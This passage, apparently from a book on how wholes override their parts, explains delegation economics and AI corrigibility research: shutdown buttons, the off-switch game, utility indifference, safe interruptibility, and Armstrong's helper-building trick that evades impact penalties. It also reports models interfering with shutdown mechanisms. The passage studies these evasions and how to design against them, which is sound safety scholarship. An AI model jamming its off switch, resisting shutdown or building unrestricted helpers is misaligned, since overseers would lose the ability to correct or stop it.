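| **0** | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
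| **0.375** | 0.625 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| **0.75** | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| **0.9** | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

A boss who knows nothing gets 0.80 because her subordinate does all the work and usually chooses something she likes. A boss who knows a moderate amount does worse, because she discourages him without being able to replace him. Supervision leaves her better off only when E is above 0.75, and even then it takes effort. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect firms to keep control of the activities they know very well from experience, where a subordinate's initiative adds little.

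This result depends on the kind of work. The subordinate in the model is searching for something good that neither side knows yet. Aghion and Tirole note that more checking makes people behave better when both sides know in advance what would be wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion. A firm can therefore audit its research department's expenses strictly and still let the department choose its own experiments. The effect on effort may be another reason closely managed subagents seem weaker, though nobody has measured it.

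The right to overrule can also discourage a part from sharing information with the whole. Suppose a subordinate knows something that would help his boss investigate the projects. If he tells her, she is more likely to learn their values and impose her own favourite, which is worth βb to him. If he keeps quiet, he is more likely to get his own way, which is worth eb to him on average because he finds a project only with probability e. So he tells her only if β is greater than e. With β = 0.5 and e = 0.8, he says nothing. If he had the final decision, he would not have this reason to keep quiet, because she could only make suggestions. When β is high, people may willingly let someone else decide, as the machine sometimes does in the off-switch game, a model of an AI that a human can shut down.

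Leaving effort aside, Aghion and Tirole compare what each side loses when the other decides. If the subordinate gets his way, the boss loses B(1 − α) on average, and if she gets hers, he loses b(1 − β). She should keep the decisions for which the ratio

B(1 − α) / b(1 − β)

is high, and leave him those for which it is low. An employee's haircut, for example, usually matters far more to the employee than to the firm. In return for such freedoms, he may accept lower pay or less say elsewhere. Aghion and Tirole observe that firms tend to let divisions decide about purchasing and manufacturing but keep control of advertising and negotiations with unions, which affect other divisions too. They think this fits the theory, but say that only more thorough studies could settle the matter.

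Such studies are difficult because real authority is hard to measure. A low count of overruled proposals can mean either that subordinates are free to decide or that they don't make proposals they expect their bosses to refuse.

### Promises not to overrule

The boss in the simplified case would like to promise not to look into the projects, since she gets 0.8 if her subordinate believes her. But if he believes her and works as hard as he can, she has a reason to look into them anyway, because his favourite project gives her only 0.8 on average and her own would give her 1.

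Suppose the work of finding out reduces her payoff by E². If she expects effort e from him, she does best by choosing E so that 2E = 1 − 0.8e. He expects this and chooses e = 1 − E. Both conditions hold when E is 1/6 and e is 5/6, which gives her a net payoff of about 0.69. If the reduction were 2E² instead, she would look less, he would work harder, and her net payoff would be about 0.76. She does better when supervision is harder because her subordinate can then count on her to do less of it.

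A boss can tie her own hands in this way by taking on more subordinates than she can properly supervise, which leaves her no time to spare for checking on them. A hobby such as golf wouldn't have the same effect, because she could interrupt it whenever she wanted to check on someone. Aghion and Tirole show that, in their model, some overload is always best for her.

An organisation can also make it expensive to reverse a decision. Suppose a division may start projects without approval, and stopping one later costs head office 5. Head office will leave the division alone if a better project would bring in an extra 2, but will intervene if it would bring in an extra 10. The division can therefore settle small matters itself, while head office can still overrule it on large ones. Aghion and Tirole compare this to impeachment, which lets a legislature take power back from a president, but only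 with great difficulty. Requiring several superiors to agree before anyone can intervene also makes overruling harder, though superiors with conflicting aims may refuse for different reasons.

Aghion and Tirole treat some delegation as binding, for example when a contract gives an employee an irrevocable right to make a certain decision. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, deny that this is possible inside an organisation. In their view, the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. She can lend a subordinate the right to decide, but the subordinate must rely on her promise not to take it back.

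Her promise may still be credible if the two will keep working together. Baker and colleagues call this arrangement a relational contract. No court enforces it, but it is self-enforcing if each side would lose more in the future by breaking it than they would gain today.

The simplified case shows roughly when such a promise will hold. The boss gets 0.80 a year if the subordinate trusts her promise and 0.69 if he doesn't, so his trust is worth about 0.11 a year to her. One year, she learns that his project is worth nothing to her and that another would bring her 1. If she overrules him and he never trusts her again, her losses will take more than nine years to exceed her gain. If she would gain only 0.3 by overruling him, they will take about three years. A boss who expects to stay for five years will therefore keep her promise in the smaller case and break it in the larger one.

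Her subordinate can work this out too, so a promise never to overrule him isn't credible. A promise to overrule him only when the stakes are high is easier to believe and still protects most of his work. Aghion and Tirole expect a patient boss with many subordinates to build this kind of reputation. She lets a project go ahead even when she knows of one she would like better, and steps in only if the project would do real damage. This differs from approving a project because she doesn't know of a better one.

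The boss was tempted to break her promise only because she had learned what the projects were worth. Baker and colleagues likewise find that information affects decisions in other ways besides helping people choose. A whole that gathers more information about its parts may make better choices but find it harder to keep its promises to them.

### Checks before overruling

Suppose Congress can hire an auditor who judges September projects correctly 70 percent of the time, and is considering whether to block every project she calls weak. It has to be able to block them in time. If the office can sign a contract before the auditor reports, and the contractor can then spend the money, Congress can't enforce the rule unless it also forbids the office to sign anything until the report arrives. That might stop good projects that can't wait.

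Congress should also be sure of the weight it gives to taxpayers, since its reason for stopping weak projects depends on it. With the original weights, an auditor who is right 70 percent of the time raises the average from 10 to 50 × 0.7 − 20 = 15, in thousands of dollars. Congress should therefore pay at most $5,000 a year for her work, even if the office carries on as before. But an office that expects to have projects blocked may put less effort into finding good ones. If the share of good projects falls from 50 to 40 percent, the average becomes

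0.4 × 0.7 × 60 − 0.6 × 0.3 × 40 = 9.6,

which is less than Congress would get by leaving the office alone, even if the auditor worked for nothing. The outcome might be better if she looked only for a fault that everyone recognises in advance, such as paying for software that the government already owns. The office could then avoid trouble by avoiding the fault, and would still have every reason to look for good projects.

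If Congress has promised to stay out of the office's purchases, it also has to consider what the office will do in later years once it stops believing such promises. Stopping a single bad project is seldom worth that loss of trust, although stopping a disastrous one may be. Before it overrules the office, Congress should consider whether it could change the office's reward instead. Letting the office carry unspent money into the next year, which worked at the Department of Justice, needs no auditor and leaves the choice of projects to the people who know most about them.

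Finally, Congress needs to know where the auditor's 70 percent figure comes from. If it comes from judging projects by offices that had nothing to fear from her, it may not last once offices know she can have their projects blocked.

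## Keeping a part from resisting the override

If an office knows that an auditor's report can stop its September project, it will prepare for her. It may describe a weak project in terms she likes, or sign the contract while she is on holiday. Suppose the project is worth $60,000 to the office and she has a 70 percent chance of stopping it. The office then expects 0.3 × $60,000 = $18,000 from the project, so it would give up as much as $42,000 to keep her away, even if it doesn't dislike her or care about its independence.

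Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) make the same argument about AI systems in *Corrigibility*. An agent that maximises a utility function U can usually achieve more of U if it keeps running and keeps U as its goal. It therefore has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off or changing its utility function, even if it understands that its programmers meant to give it a different one. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite this incentive. A corrigible agent also doesn't deceive its programmers, and it repairs broken safety devices or at least reports them.

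To make the problem manageable, they consider an agent with a shutdown button and set five conditions. The agent should:

- shut down when someone presses the button;
- not try to prevent anyone from pressing it;
- not press it or get someone else to press it;
- build other agents only if those agents obey shutdown commands too;
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

They found no design that met all five.

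*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a 2024 result by Thornley about an agent that can press its shutdown button, leave it alone or block it. Under six assumptions, including that the agent has transitive preferences and plans by reasoning backwards from the end, it picks the prospect it likes best. It therefore blocks the button if it expects to do more good by running, and presses it if it expects to do harm by running.

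It is less clear how many real agents would have the first kind of goal. Alexander Turner and colleagues argued that agents tend to avoid shutdown because most ways of shuffling the values an agent gives to outcomes produce an agent that avoids it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that this says little about how any particular agent will behave. That seems right, because designers and training processes don't pick goals by shuffling. But the objection doesn't help anyone, such as the office, whose part already has a goal that shutdown would frustrate. There is also some direct evidence from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which reported in 2025 that several leading language models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when the researchers had told them not to.

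### The off-switch game

A part may accept an override willingly if it thinks the overseer knows something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that wants whatever a human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

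Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. A human who knows the action's value and chooses sensibly will permit it only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The robot therefore waits rather than acting at once or switching itself off.

In general, if U is the action's value and π(U) is the probability that the human permits an action of that value, the robot's incentive to wait is

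Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. They compare this to the standard result that free information can't make a decision worse on average. Their result depends on the human's choice being informative. If lightning were as likely to disable the robot before a good action as before a bad one, the robot would do better to protect itself from it.

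A part of a larger agent usually has goals of its own, which changes the calculation. Let +10 and −10 now be what the action is worth to the part. The overseer permits it with probability q when it is good for the part, and with probability 1 − q when it is bad for the part. Deferring is then worth

0.7 × q × 10 − 0.3 × (1 − q) × 10 = 10q − 3,

and acting is still worth 4, so the part defers only if q is above 0.7. An overseer with the same goals and perfect judgment has a q of 1, and deferring to her is worth 7. If q is 0.6, deferring is worth 3, and the part will get around her if it can. A low q may mean that she has different goals or that she makes mistakes. The part has the same reason to avoid her in both cases.

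### When the part is sure of itself

The threshold is 0.7 because the part is 70 percent confident that the action is good. More generally, let p be the part's confidence and q the chance that the overseer judges the action correctly by the part's standards. If p is more than a half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10(p + q − 1). The difference is 10(q − p), so the part defers only when q is greater than p. A part that is 95 percent sure of its plan will defer only to an overseer who would judge it correctly more than 95 percent of the time. As a part gathers evidence and becomes more confident, it will therefore defer to fewer overseers.

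Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, and in some cases they approve of it. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch, since it is clear what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. They prove that a robot with no doubt about the human's preferences waits for the human's decision only if the human is perfectly rational. They also point out that this decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, gather the information it needs, and then decide for itself. Alignment researchers call the wider difficulty the problem of fully updated deference, because a machine that has learned all it can from people has no reason left to defer to them.

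A designer could keep the part unsure what its goal should be. But a part that is too unsure can't tell which action to propose, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the resulting loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. Uncertainty about how to achieve a fixed goal doesn't help. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine whose task is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants would do this better, and study people to find out, but still resist everyone who tries to stop it from drugging them.

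Later work generalizes the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves it for any beliefs the robot may have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases in which the human and the robot see different things. Giving the human more information can make the robot less willing to wait, because the human also learns something from the robot's decision to wait. So training a better auditor won't necessarily make offices more willing to consult her.

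### Compensating the part for being stopped

The whole can try to make the part indifferent to being stopped, instead of relying on the part's doubts. The pastry cook in the earlier example got 10 from a finished cake and nothing from an interrupted one, so she would gladly have wedged the kitchen door shut. If the restaurant paid her 10 for each interruption, she would have no reason to. At 8 she would still wedge the door if that were easy enough, and at 12 she might send her friends to dinner to cause a rush. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with their shutdown button will accept some loss to prevent shutdown if the reward for shutting down is too low, and some loss to cause shutdown if the reward is too high.

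A fixed payment also goes out of date. If a rich customer orders a cake that is worth 15 to the cook, 10 is no longer enough. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a version of utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford, had proposed. It recalculates the compensation for each action the agent might take. Let N be the agent's normal utility and S a utility function that rewards a proper shutdown. After an action a, the agent gets N if nobody presses the button, and S + f(a) if someone does, where

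f(a) = E[N, if nobody presses] − E[S, if someone presses].

Both expectations are calculated for that action. The agent expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will give up nothing to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down properly once the button is pressed, because f(a) is by then fixed and only S depends on what it does next.

Before the button is pressed, this agent behaves as if nobody will press it. Soares and colleagues use a coin flip to show how this can go wrong. The agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected normal utility, given that the button isn't pressed, rises to 10. The compensation rises with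 it, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its own button might instead do something destructive after every bad outcome to make people press it.

The agent also has no reason to make its helpers obey. Suppose it is writing software for heavy building machines and can save a little effort by leaving out the code that stops them. With invented figures, the saving is worth 1, and the harm from machines that keep running after a shutdown is 1,000.

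| | Machines that stop | Machines that keep running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **N, if nobody presses** | 99 | 100 |
| **S, if someone presses** | 0 | −1,000 |
| **Compensation f** | 99 | 1,100 |
| **Total, if someone presses** | 99 | 100 |

The compensation cancels the penalty, so the agent chooses the dangerous machines to gain 1, and would do so even if the penalty were a million. Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about "what if nobody presses" might solve the coin problem. They think the machine problem is harder, because the technique works by compensating the agent for what it loses by a shutdown. Armstrong's own version avoids the machine problem, but it leads the agent to act as if it had false beliefs, and so to take bad gambles.

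*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer for utility maximisers and proves that it works in a large class of environments. Agents with this layer have an incentive to protect its main elements. The proof covers only environments that Holtman calls non-hostile. In other environments, something may be strong enough to break the layer.

### Learning nothing from an interruption

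Indifference concerns what an agent plans to do, but an agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions without planning anything. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to switch the robot off and carry it in, so it gets nothing. Going outside brings an average reward of 0.5 per trip, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owners wanted the boxes carried in.

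Their remedy treats an interruption as a brief change in the robot's own behaviour and not as a fact about the world, like rain. The robot should learn to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on a detail of the learning method. Two common methods keep an estimate of what each action is worth and move it towards a target after every step:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action);
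- Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action it actually takes).

Here γ is a number below 1, assumed to be close to 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A Q-learning robot values going out at about 1, however often people stop it, because the best it can do outside is carry a box for a reward of 1. A Sarsa robot averages the trips on which it carried a box with those on which people switched it off, so it values going out at about 0.5 and stays in. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense and that Sarsa isn't. They fix Sarsa by changing its update to use an action the robot would have chosen by itself instead of the one it took during the interruption.

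The guarantee holds in the long run, but it requires the robot to sometimes ignore the button. The robot has to keep trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if people always interrupt it in the same place. In one version, it ignores a press at step t with probability c/log t, where c is a constant of at most 1. If c is 1, the robot still ignores about 7 percent of presses after a million steps. A smaller c makes it more obedient, but it then learns more slowly about the situations in which people tend to stop it.

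Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the robot's reward is correct, so it has nothing to learn from being stopped. In the off-switch game, by contrast, an override is valuable because it shows the robot that it was wrong about what people want. A cook who ignores the meaning of interruptions will keep starting cakes on busy evenings, which the restaurant wants if the rush is bad luck but not if the cakes are a mistake. Safe interruptibility is therefore best suited to interruptions unrelated to the quality of the work. Even then, it doesn't cover interruptions that the part should prepare for, such as a shutdown at two o'clock every night, and Orseau and Armstrong leave these for future work.

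### When several parts learn at once

A whole with many parts can't simply give each of them a safely interruptible learning method. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars gain by going fast and lose a little by getting too close. Adam often takes over and brakes, but never when Bob's car is right behind him, because he fears a crash. Although nobody ever interrupts Bob's car, it learns to prevent Adam's interruptions by following too closely, which lets it keep up its speed. When the road is icy and Adam needs to brake, he no longer dares to because Bob's car is too close.

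In a simpler example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and get a reward if they match. Suppose the second agent usually plays 1 but experiments by choosing at random in 20 percent of turns. If the first agent plays 0, they match 10 percent of the time. If an operator then forces the second agent to play 1 in half of all turns, they match only 5 percent of the time. A first agent that sees only its own choices and rewards will underestimate the value of playing 0. The same can happen between departments. If head office stops a supplier's trucks and nobody tells the department waiting for the delivery, that department will see the supplier as unreliable.

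El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if every agent sees what all the others do and learns the value of each combination of actions. That soon becomes impractical because the combinations multiply with every added agent. Alternatively, all the agents can receive a signal whenever someone interrupts any of them, and leave those steps out of their learning. This works in the model because interruptions depend on the situation before a step, not on where the step leads. If people interrupted a car only after it had reached a certain bridge, and the car discarded those records, it would learn that the bridge was impossible to reach. The proofs also assume that each agent stores its estimates in a table. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect neural networks to need more care because they might learn too much from the situations that interruptions push them into.

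### No preference about when to stop

Thornley would give an agent preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths of time. As discussed earlier, it is disputed whether such gaps in an agent's preferences would last. To see how they work if they do, suppose a robot works until the evening unless people switch it off at noon. It can leave its off button alone or spend some effort jamming it.

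| | Value if it stops at noon | Value if it stops in the evening | Chance that it stops at noon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Leave the button alone** | 5 | 12 | 50% |
| **Jam the button** | 4 | 11 | 1% |

An ordinary maximiser expects 8.5 from leaving the button alone and 10.93 from jamming it, so it jams the button. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for stopping at noon and stopping in the evening. Jamming is worse in both cases, and the agent doesn't count the longer working day as a benefit, so it leaves the button alone. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each stopping time is.

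Unlike utility indifference, this approach needs no compensation that someone has to keep up to date. But the agent avoids jamming the button only because jamming would leave it with less of what it values. If jamming took nothing away, its preferences would give it no reason not to jam. Ignoring how likely each shutdown time is can also make the agent plan badly. Suppose it is 99 percent certain that people will switch the robot off at noon, and otherwise they will do so in the evening. Steady work is worth 10 whenever it stops, while spending the morning on preparations is worth 0 at noon and 25 in the evening. Steady work is clearly better, because preparing has an expected value of only 0.25. An agent that gives the two times equal weight values preparing at 12.5, so it spends the morning preparing. Thornley argues that his agents would still be useful. This may be so where shutdowns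 are rare, but departments that planned this way would serve a firm badly if it reorganised every year.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets a related condition for a machine that serves a human. Its preferences about the task and its preferences about being on or off shouldn't depend on each other. Utilities are "non-Archimedean" when no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another.

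### Putting obedience above the job

A designer can get close to that with ordinary numbers by giving some goals far more weight than others. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five utility functions. From most to least important, they reward it for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding effects that can't be undone, and doing its task. The agent maximises their weighted sum.

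Suppose the weights are 60, 40, 30, 21 and 1, and the task is worth between −10 and 10. The agent scores +1 for deference if it proposes an action and waits, and −1 if it acts unasked or switches itself off. Deference has a weight of 60, so acting unasked lowers the agent's total score by 120, while the task can raise it by at most 20. Nayebi proves that if the weights are far enough apart, the best policy in a single round is always to wait, leave the off switch alone, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects, and to do the task as well as possible within those limits.

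In the off-switch game, the part stopped deferring once it was more confident in its plan than in its overseer. Nayebi's agent defers no matter how confident it is, even if q is 0.4. This helps when the part is confident and wrong, but not when the overseer has poor judgment, as a toddler does. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do harm and that a beneficial agent can be incorrigible. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume that the human stops every action she expects to be worse than a shutdown, and that a shutdown does no harm on average.

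Over many rounds, the guarantee covers only agents that value a reward in the next round at less than an eleventh of the same reward now (γ < 1/11). It requires three safety margins, which depend on the weights, to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest reward the agent could get in one round. Under Nayebi's definitions, the smallest margin is always less than a fifth of that reward, so γ must be below 1/11. Larger weights don't help, because they raise the margins and the largest reward together. His condition for a guaranteed benefit over many rounds is even stricter. It applies only if the agent's least useful safe round is as useful as a round can be, and it then allows no error.

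Nayebi's approach also depends on measuring deference, truthfulness and the rest. He suggests ways to do this in current language models, such as checking their statements against known facts, and regards the accuracy of these measurements as the main remaining problem. Soares and colleagues had criticised this general approach ten years earlier. If an agent would gain by misleading its programmers, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for ways of misleading them that don't meet the definition of deception. They compare the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster to counteract a heating coil that burns the bread. The criticism is less damaging to Nayebi's approach than to one that adds a small penalty to a large incentive, since his agent gains so little from the task by comparison. But it still applies wherever the agent's learned measure of deference differs from deference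 itself.

Testing can't prove that a program will only ever print 1s. Nayebi proves that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary agent will ever misbehave, because such a method could also tell whether any computer program will finish running, which no method can do. He also shows that it is practical to check whether an agent will misbehave within a limited number of steps.

### Helpers outside the rule

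All these designs restrict one agent, but a restricted agent can sometimes make another agent that is not restricted. Armstrong gives an example in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. A robot on a grid gets a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. To keep it from gaining too much power, its designers penalise it whenever it becomes able to reach a red button sooner than it could have at the start. The short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot has to take a longer route to avoid the penalty.

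However, the robot can build a helper and send it down the short corridor. When the helper is next to the red button, the robot is still at its starting point, as many moves from the button as before. The robot's own power hasn't grown, so it incurs no penalty and gets its reward sooner. It can also avoid a penalty for building the helper by programming the helper to do nothing as long as the robot itself heads for the red button. The penalty depends on what would happen if the robot headed for the button, and in that case the helper would make no difference.

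The trick works only if the robot can't command the helper. If the helper obeyed when the robot shouted "go south," the robot could get the red button pressed in one move, and the penalty would apply. So a rule against having too much power gives the robot a reason to make helpers that don't obey it. Armstrong finds that a rule against losing power has the opposite effect, since the robot can then give up its legs only to a helper that still obeys it.

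People can do the same. Suppose a company forbids each of its regional managers to control more than $10,000. One manager persuades a client to give an independent contractor a large budget and instructions that she can't change later. She controls no more money than before, but the contractor is spending far more than $10,000 on her project, and neither she nor the company can stop it.

To count the helper's power as the robot's, designers would have to recognise a helper, and Armstrong points out that the robot could use a boulder instead. Momentum keeps a boulder rolling past the red button from turning towards it, just as a program keeps a helper from doing so. Kenton and colleagues' test doesn't help designers recognise a helper with a fixed program, because such a helper fails it, as the thermostat did. Designers might do better to look at effects, such as what will happen to the red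 button, than to look for agents and measure what each could do.

Nayebi's fourth utility function extends the kind of penalty that Armstrong's robot evades. To control helpers, Nayebi requires every agent to pass on all five utility functions unchanged to any agent it creates, instead of relying on that penalty. This is sensible, but the requirement has to hold at every level. If each agent in a chain has a 95 percent chance of making the next one obedient, and a disobedient agent never makes an obedient one, obedience has about a 77 percent chance (0.95⁵) of surviving five steps and about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten.

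The whole can depend less on the chain by controlling something that every level needs, such as electricity or the payroll. It can then stop a helper it doesn't know about by cutting off the supply. This fails if the helper has found another source, and a helper that wants to finish its job has a reason to look for one.

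## How overriding works in bodies and in human self-control

People also control themselves by cutting off a supply. A gambler may bring only as much cash as he is willing to lose and tell his friends not to lend him more, even if he asks. Shefrin and Thaler (1978) use this example in an early version of *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, which treats a person as an organisation whose parts have different goals. Thaler and Shefrin (1981) published the final version. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) listed its planner-doer model among Thaler's contributions to economics in the year he won the Nobel prize.

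### A planner and its doers

The model gives each person one planner and one doer for each period. Each doer decides how much to spend in its period and cares only about the satisfaction it gets then. The planner cares about every period but doesn't control any spending directly. If the first doer could borrow freely, it would spend the person's entire lifetime income and leave the later doers nothing.

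The planner can respond by imposing a rule that removes some of a doer's options, such as a ban on borrowing. Or it can let the doer choose but change what the doer gets out of spending. Shefrin and Thaler give the example of guilt, which makes a doer stop spending sooner but also makes it enjoy its purchases less.

Suppose a student has $100 to last two weeks. Spending c dollars in a week gives that week's doer a satisfaction of √c, and the planner wants the highest total. With guilt of strength θ, the first doer's satisfaction becomes

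√c − θc,

which is highest at c = 1/(4θ²). At that point guilt has taken away exactly half of the doer's pleasure. The planner therefore chooses θ to maximise ½√c + √(100 − c), which gives c = 20. The second doer needs no guilt, because it can spend only what is left.

| | First week | Second week | Total satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **No control** | $100 | $0 | 10.0 |
| **Guilt** | $20 | $80 | 11.2 |
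| **A rule of $50 a week** | $50 | $50 | 14.1 |

The rule does best because it doesn't reduce the student's pleasure. But if a $50 bill arrives in the first week, the rule leaves the student nothing else to spend that week, and the total falls to 7.1. Having no control would have given the same total, while splitting the remaining $50 between the weeks would have given 10. Rules also need someone to enforce them, and Shefrin and Thaler point out that it is hard to define all the legitimate exceptions in advance.

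They expect people to mix the two methods, as firms do. A bank can use credit scores to decide the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to its loan officer, except when the applicant is the officer's friend or relative. Similarly, many people forbid themselves to borrow except for a house or a car. Such rules can lead to choices that look foolish. Some savers borrowed against their own savings accounts at a higher interest rate than the accounts paid, apparently because they had a rule against withdrawing their savings. Other people change their rewards. Some college basketball players who had already signed professional contracts asked for a large bonus payable on graduation.

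The model doesn't assume that an earlier preference should override a later one. Shefrin and Thaler imagine a man who prefers fish in the afternoon and meat at dinner time. He shops in the afternoon, but that is no reason to buy fish. The planner does have grounds to intervene if the man always orders too much when he is hungry and can smell the kitchen, because he himself regards that as a mistake. The planner's authority depends on this judgment, which the mathematics assumes.

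### Pigeons that remove a temptation

Shefrin and Thaler support their model mostly with everyday examples, and they could choose ones that fit it. Experiments on pigeons are a cleaner test of whether an animal will give up an option to protect a later reward.

In *Commitment, choice and self-control*, Rachlin and Green (1972) offered pigeons either two seconds of access to grain at once or four seconds of access after a four-second delay. The birds always took the smaller, immediate reward. Rachlin and Green then gave them an earlier choice between facing the same decision later and having only the larger, delayed reward available. When this choice came long enough in advance, the birds chose to have only the larger reward available.

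*Impulse control in pigeons* (Ainslie, 1974) tested whether pigeons would use a separate key to commit in advance to a larger, later reward. A pigeon got a small amount of food at once if it pecked one key, and a larger amount later if it didn't. Most of the birds pecked on more than 95 percent of trials. Ainslie then added a key of another colour, which the bird could peck earlier to stop the first key from appearing. Three of the ten pigeons consistently pecked it. They left it alone when it didn't have that effect, so they weren't just pecking any lit key. Their behaviour shows that an animal can learn to commit itself in advance without language or a theory of its own weakness.

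It may not need a planner either. Suppose a reward's value is its size divided by one plus the delay in seconds. With T seconds to go before the smaller reward, Rachlin and Green's two rewards are worth

2/(1 + T) and 4/(5 + T).

At T = 0 these are 2 and 0.8, so the bird prefers the smaller reward. At T = 10 they are about 0.18 and 0.27, so it prefers the larger one. The preference reverses at T = 3. If each second of delay instead reduced the value of every reward by the same percentage, the preference would never reverse, and the bird would have no reason to commit. *Cognitive requirements of competing neuro-behavioral decision systems* describes how Ainslie interpreted such reversals in people as a contest between interests.

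Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, think commitment is best explained by a brain with several decision systems that discount the future at different rates. Suppose a pigeon is choosing between 2 units of food and 4 units that arrive later. It gives 60 percent of the weight to a system that counts only food available immediately, and 40 percent to one that counts all food equally, whenever it arrives. When the small reward is available, it scores 2 and the large one scores 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Ten seconds earlier, the small reward scores 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the large one still scores 1.6. The pigeon's preference reverses, although neither system's does. A single curved discount function predicts the same reversal, so the pigeons' choices alone can't show how many systems a pigeon has.

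People also seem to do better by removing a temptation than by resisting it. *Restricting Temptations* reports two laboratory studies, with 58 and 20 participants. People were more likely to get a larger, later reward if they could give up the smaller one in advance than if they had to resist it, and having this option helped the most impulsive participants most.

### Deadlines, and a study that nobody should rely on

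For more than twenty years, the best-known evidence about self-imposed deadlines came from a 2002 paper by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. *Psychological Science* retracted it on 2 September 2026, as Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) reports. In its main experiment, 60 students supposedly had three weeks to proofread three texts. They were supposedly paid ten cents for each error they found and lost a dollar for each day late. A third had weekly deadlines, a third chose their own, and a third had only a final deadline. Ariely and Wertenbroch claimed that weekly deadlines worked best and self-imposed ones helped somewhat.

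Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), who examine suspicious data on their blog Data Colada, analysed the original files in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*. The students with weekly deadlines had made 136 corrections on average, against 71 for those with only a final deadline, a larger difference than that between men's and women's heights. Of the 20 students with only a final deadline, 18 had made exactly the same number of corrections in each of the three texts as another student. Students who did well on one text were hardly more likely to do well on the next. Simonsohn and his colleagues concluded that someone had tampered with the data or made them up. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, found the evidence convincing and asked the journal to retract the paper. Ariely (2026) wrote in *An Update* that he could not settle the questions about the data from his records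 or memory.

In *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the experiment with 124 new participants and doubled the pay and penalties. About 90 percent of the people who could set themselves binding deadlines did so, but the type of deadline had no detectable effect on errors found, days late or money earned. Even with weekly deadlines, participants handed in only 52 percent of the texts. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but not one as large as the original study claimed.

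Other experiments suggest that deadlines can do harm. Hyndman and Bisin describe one by Burger and colleagues, who paid people $95 if they studied for 75 hours over five weeks. More than 60 percent of those with only a final deadline succeeded, compared with about 40 percent of those who also had to meet weekly targets. A deadline takes away the chance to do the work later under better conditions. And like the supervisors in control theory, which can forbid an action but can't make one happen, a deadline can add a penalty for lateness but can't make the doer start work.

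Commitments that only require a person to leave something alone have a better record. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered randomly chosen clients of a Philippine bank an account that locked up their money until a date or balance they had picked. Only 28 percent accepted, but after a year average savings among everyone offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) changed the reward instead, letting smokers deposit money that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Eleven percent signed up, and smokers who were offered the deposit were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who weren't. Both methods can work, but most people turned them down. Wertenbroch cites both experiments as evidence that people want to bind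 themselves, a finding he thinks survives the retraction.

### Whether long-term motives win

According to the earlier argument, a drinker's long-term motive should eventually win because the short-term one does nothing to preserve itself. The planner-doer model makes this precise, since today's doer gets nothing from next month's spending and so has no reason to oppose a rule that begins next month.

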